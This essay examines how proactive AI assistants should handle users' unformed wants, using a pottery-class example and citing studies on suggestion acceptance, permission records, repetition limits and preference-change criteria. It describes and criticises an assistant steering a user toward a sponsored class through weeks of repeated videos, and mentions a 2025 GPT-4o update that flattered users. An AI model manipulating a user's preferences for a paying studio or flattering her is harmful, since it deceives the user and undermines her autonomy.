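The assistant should prepare the refund claim and wait for approval, as it does in OpenAI's example. Sending the claim without approval would be better only if the assistant were more than 99.5 per cent sure. The result for pottery is less convincing. Booking is the best option only because people tend to go along with whatever is in their calendars. The result also assumes that loving pottery would be worth $100 to her, although she doesn't have that taste. If it were worth $40, going would lose her $2 on average, and both suggesting and booking would be worse than saying nothing.

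### Why it fails for unformed wants

In Horvitz's rule, *p* is the probability that the user has a particular goal. She has no goal that calls for pottery, so *p* is about zero, and an assistant that followed the rule literally would never mention the class. The calculation above avoided this by replacing "she wants it" with "she would love it". That changes the rule, because LookOut's user either wants an appointment or doesn't, whatever the program does, so the same *p* applies to acting and to doing nothing. A user with an unformed want comes to love pottery only if she encounters it, and her chance of loving it may depend on who introduces it and how. The assistant therefore needs a separate probability for each way of introducing it and one for saying nothing, but it sees the result of only the option it chooses.

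Companies are tempted to use the user's acceptance rate in place of her chance of loving the class. If a developer does this when her acceptance rate is 40 per cent, the estimated value of going rises from $16 to $28. If weeks of potters' videos then raise her acceptance rate to 70 per cent, the estimate reaches $64, although her chance of loving the class may still be 30 per cent. The developer would then be justifying more videos with an increase that the videos themselves caused.

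Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Proactive Service Agents* that an assistant learns when a user rejects a suggestion, but when it stays silent it doesn't find out whether she needed help. If developers reward acceptance, the assistant will favour moments when people say yes easily and may overlook other people who would benefit. An considers evaluation the field's main obstacle. Health apps can send prompts at random times and soon afterwards check an agreed outcome, such as how far people walk, but a general assistant has no such agreed outcome.

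Asking doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues show that an answer has value as information only if it could change what the assistant believes, what it may do or what it should do next. If the user would say yes to pottery 40 per cent of the time whether or not she would love it, her yes leaves the forecast that she would love it at 30 per cent. It gives the assistant permission but no information about her taste, and the question may have affected her answer. Open questions steer people too. "What would you like to do more of in the evenings?" implies that her evenings need filling, and she can answer only with things she has heard of.

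The assistant also needs permission, which Tang and colleagues treat separately from prediction. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only her actual consent or withdrawal can change it. No expected benefit can make up for missing permission. If her permission to "make bookings" doesn't cover new hobbies, the assistant may not book the class, even though booking had the highest value in the table.

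### What waiting costs

An assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, when it may know more. LookOut, for example, could wait a minute to see whether the user opened her calendar. Waiting helps less with pottery, because the assistant would learn nothing about whether she would like it from ten more Thursdays she spent at home.

Waiting can also make people miss things they would have enjoyed. If an assistant never mentions pottery to 1,000 users like her, about 300 people who would have loved it may never find out. None of them will complain, so a company that counts complaints will see no harm in silence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* makes a similar case for a service that prepares a daily briefing without being asked, saying that chatbots are otherwise "limited by what you know to ask for". An assistant that only waits leaves people with what they already know and what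 their friends and advertisers happen to show them.

### What people do with unrequested help

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long study by Google DeepMind and Cornell of 16 people from a large software company. They wrote in an editor where AI "partners" followed their text and keystrokes and offered help at moments such as a pause or the end of a sentence. Participants could create their own partners, choosing what each was for and when it should step in. An offer appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it.

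The partners made 1,100 offers, and the writers ignored 58 per cent of them. They opened 20 per cent only to read or discuss the suggestion, and had the partner write or revise text in the other 22 per cent. They ignored 64 per cent of offers that followed a pause, since a pause may mean that a writer is either stuck or thinking. Yet they rated the partners' helpfulness 8.1 out of 10 and their timeliness 7.9. So people can value an assistant whose offers they mostly ignore, at least when ignoring them takes no effort.

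The partners phrased their suggestions as questions, and participants generally liked this because it left them in control. One objected that a question is little use to someone who doesn't know what she has overlooked: "you actually have to tell me what I missed". Similarly, asking a user an open question about her evenings is little use if she has never thought about pottery. Another participant said that a partner's suggestion about a software bug "became like a kind of my idea". If this is common, people may later be unable to say which of their ideas, or wants, came from the assistant.

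This exploratory study had no comparison group, and all the participants already used AI for writing. They had also told the partners what kind of help they wanted, so most of the offers served goals they already had.

Studies of gift-giving suggest that people who guess what others want are overconfident. Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn reported five studies in *Give Them What They Want* (2011), including surveys about wedding and birthday presents and an experiment with online wish lists. Recipients appreciated requested gifts more than unrequested ones. Givers expected both to be equally welcome because they overestimated how thoughtful recipients would find an unrequested gift. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct, which she denies, in other papers, so independent replications would be especially useful.

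Even if the findings are sound, they apply more to wants people already have than to wants they have never formed. People can't put something they have never considered on a wish list, and their gratitude for a present doesn't show what they will enjoy a year later. The findings do give an assistant a reason not to assume that a surprise will please its user more than something she asked for.

### Safeguards on what the assistant does and shows

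User-set approval rules stop an assistant from treating its forecast of what a user will want as permission to act. Dots already request approval before they pay for anything, but the request doesn't include their reason for proposing the purchase, and they may not ask before booking a free class. A better rule for this case would let the user allow routine bookings but require the assistant to check before signing her up for anything new.

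The assistant could disclose the missing reason by writing, "I suggested this because you bake and like folk music, and the studio pays us if you book." Revealing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence in the British experiment, but labelling books as sponsored made little difference. Explanations can also make a suggestion more persuasive. In the writing study, each partner began by describing what the writer seemed to be trying to do, and one participant said this gave him confidence that the suggestion would be relevant. A user may likewise trust a pottery suggestion more when the assistant mentions her baking, even if people who bake are no more likely than others to enjoy pottery.

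An assistant could also offer several activities instead of one, so she can compare pottery with printmaking and a choir. Research on email writing, summarised in bidt's *How can interactive AI help us write emails?*, found that showing more suggestions at once made people more likely to accept one but slower to choose. More acceptances don't have to mean better suggestions. If she has an independent 20 per cent chance of liking the look of each activity, she has a 49 per cent chance of liking the look of at least one of three. Whoever writes the list can still favour pottery with a livelier description. Varying the order and describing every activity in the same detail would help, as would making it easy to answer "none of these".

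A reversible trial lets her judge the class from experience, and a cooling-off period lets her reconsider once any pressure has worn off. European Union law gives most online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, but it exempts leisure services booked for a particular date, which would probably include a paid pottery class on Thursday. Even people who have the right to cancel may not use it. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses covered by cooling-off rules and reported in 2014 that customers rarely cancelled, which may mean that they were satisfied or that they hadn't got round to it. If the trial ended unless she renewed it, she wouldn't stay enrolled just because she had failed to cancel, although the trial itself could still change her taste.

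Limits on repetition address the weeks of videos more directly. In 1989, the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments and found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, though boredom can reduce the effect. A company could allow one mention of pottery a month unless the user shows interest. The limit would have to cover the whole assistant, because pottery could appear in a recipe photograph, a video and an event listing, and a program that counts each separately might not connect them. The limit would also rule out some harmless ways of acquiring a taste (many people like olives only after several tries), so the user should be able to lift it.

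### An adviser that argues with its user

Some philosophers want assistants to help users reason about their wants instead of just predicting what they want. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers an adviser that models both the user as she is and the person she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer.

The difficulty is that the user's hopes change. If the adviser always follows her latest ambition, it may help her, in a moment of weakness, abandon something she cares about. If it holds her to her original ambition, it may stop her from changing her mind. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. The proposed answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser points out gaps between what the user values, what she hopes to value and what she does, and the two discuss what the gaps mean.

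Suppose she said in January that she wanted to make things by hand, but she has stayed home every Thursday since. The adviser could ask whether she has lost interest or just finds it hard to start. Either answer would be useful, and it would come from her. Lang's case is philosophical, so it doesn't show that such conversations work. They could also become a sales technique, because reminding someone of a broken resolution is an effective way to make her feel she ought to book something. The user in the original pottery case has no resolution to discuss, so if the adviser told her she was neglecting her creativity, it would be inventing a gap between her intentions and her actions.

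### Limits on changing a person

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change people's preferences and try to specify which changes are acceptable. An assistant should aim at the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty in the pottery case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much | A new hobby often competes with older commitments |
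| Reflective endorsement | She shouldn't regret the result at the end of the period | A successful campaign can produce the approval |
| Bounded influence | The assistant shouldn't move her preferences too far from a baseline | Somebody has to choose the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors shouldn't grow | She can learn true things about pottery from a biased selection |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the assistant is of her preferences, the more it should keep her options open | A weekly course closes off other uses of the evening |

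Bounded influence is the most relevant to the paid campaign. Suppose her interest in pottery would have stayed at 5 out of 100 without the assistant, but rises to 10, 15, 20 and 25 over four weeks. The gaps from the baseline are 5, 10, 15 and 20, which add up to 50. A limit of 40 on the total would rule the campaign out, as would a limit of 15 on the gap in any one week. Kanwal and Tran describe this second limit as a restriction on speed, but their formula measures only how far her interest is from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump of 15 points.

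Both limits would also restrict an honest introduction that she loved. Kanwal and Tran suggest different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor for an educational program. For pottery, the baseline might be a well-informed friend with nothing to sell, but nobody has measured how much such a friend would change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran also leave open what the limits should be and how to measure preferences, and they present the framework as a starting point. For now, its main practical use may be to make a company state in advance how much change it would consider too much.

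### Judging by opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden would avoid measuring the user's preferences at all. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people's preferences are often too unstable to serve as a standard of what is good for them, and proposes judging an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they may turn out to want. He imagines someone who regards all her choices as her own, including those that contradict her earlier ones. She wants to be free to act on her future wants and doesn't need anyone to approve them.

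On this criterion, a person has at least as much opportunity if she keeps every option she had and gains another. A suggestion to try pottery passes if she can easily ignore it, because she can still stay at home. The assistant doesn't have to predict whether she will love pottery. A booking also passes if she can cancel it for free. If a late cancellation costs $10, she has lost the option of staying at home for nothing.

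The criterion can't determine which activity to suggest. If one assistant tells her about pottery and another about printmaking, neither set of options contains the other. It is also unclear whether an option counts if she has never heard of it. If it does, an assistant that says nothing doesn't reduce her options, because the studio was open all along. If it doesn't, the criterion ranks 200 suggestions a day above three, although she could hardly read them all. Sugden's proposal therefore gives an assistant a good reason to leave options open, but little guidance on which ones to mention.

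### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards" and to respect people's "right to make decisions within their own purview". The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, and that people should return because it is useful to them, not out of compulsion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly tells its models to consider the intent behind instructions and, when they act for users, to keep to an "agreed-upon scope of autonomy". It also forbids them to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. When OpenAI announced advertisements in January 2026, it said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

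These rules fit the refund well, because the user already wants to avoid overpaying, even if she hasn't said so. They help less with pottery, where she has no such goal. Another part of Anthropic's constitution applies to the paid campaign. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that followed this would either tell her about the weeks of videos or not show them.

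Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. A company that wants to know whether its assistant respects users' unformed wants would have to test what the assistant does over months, including what it shows them.
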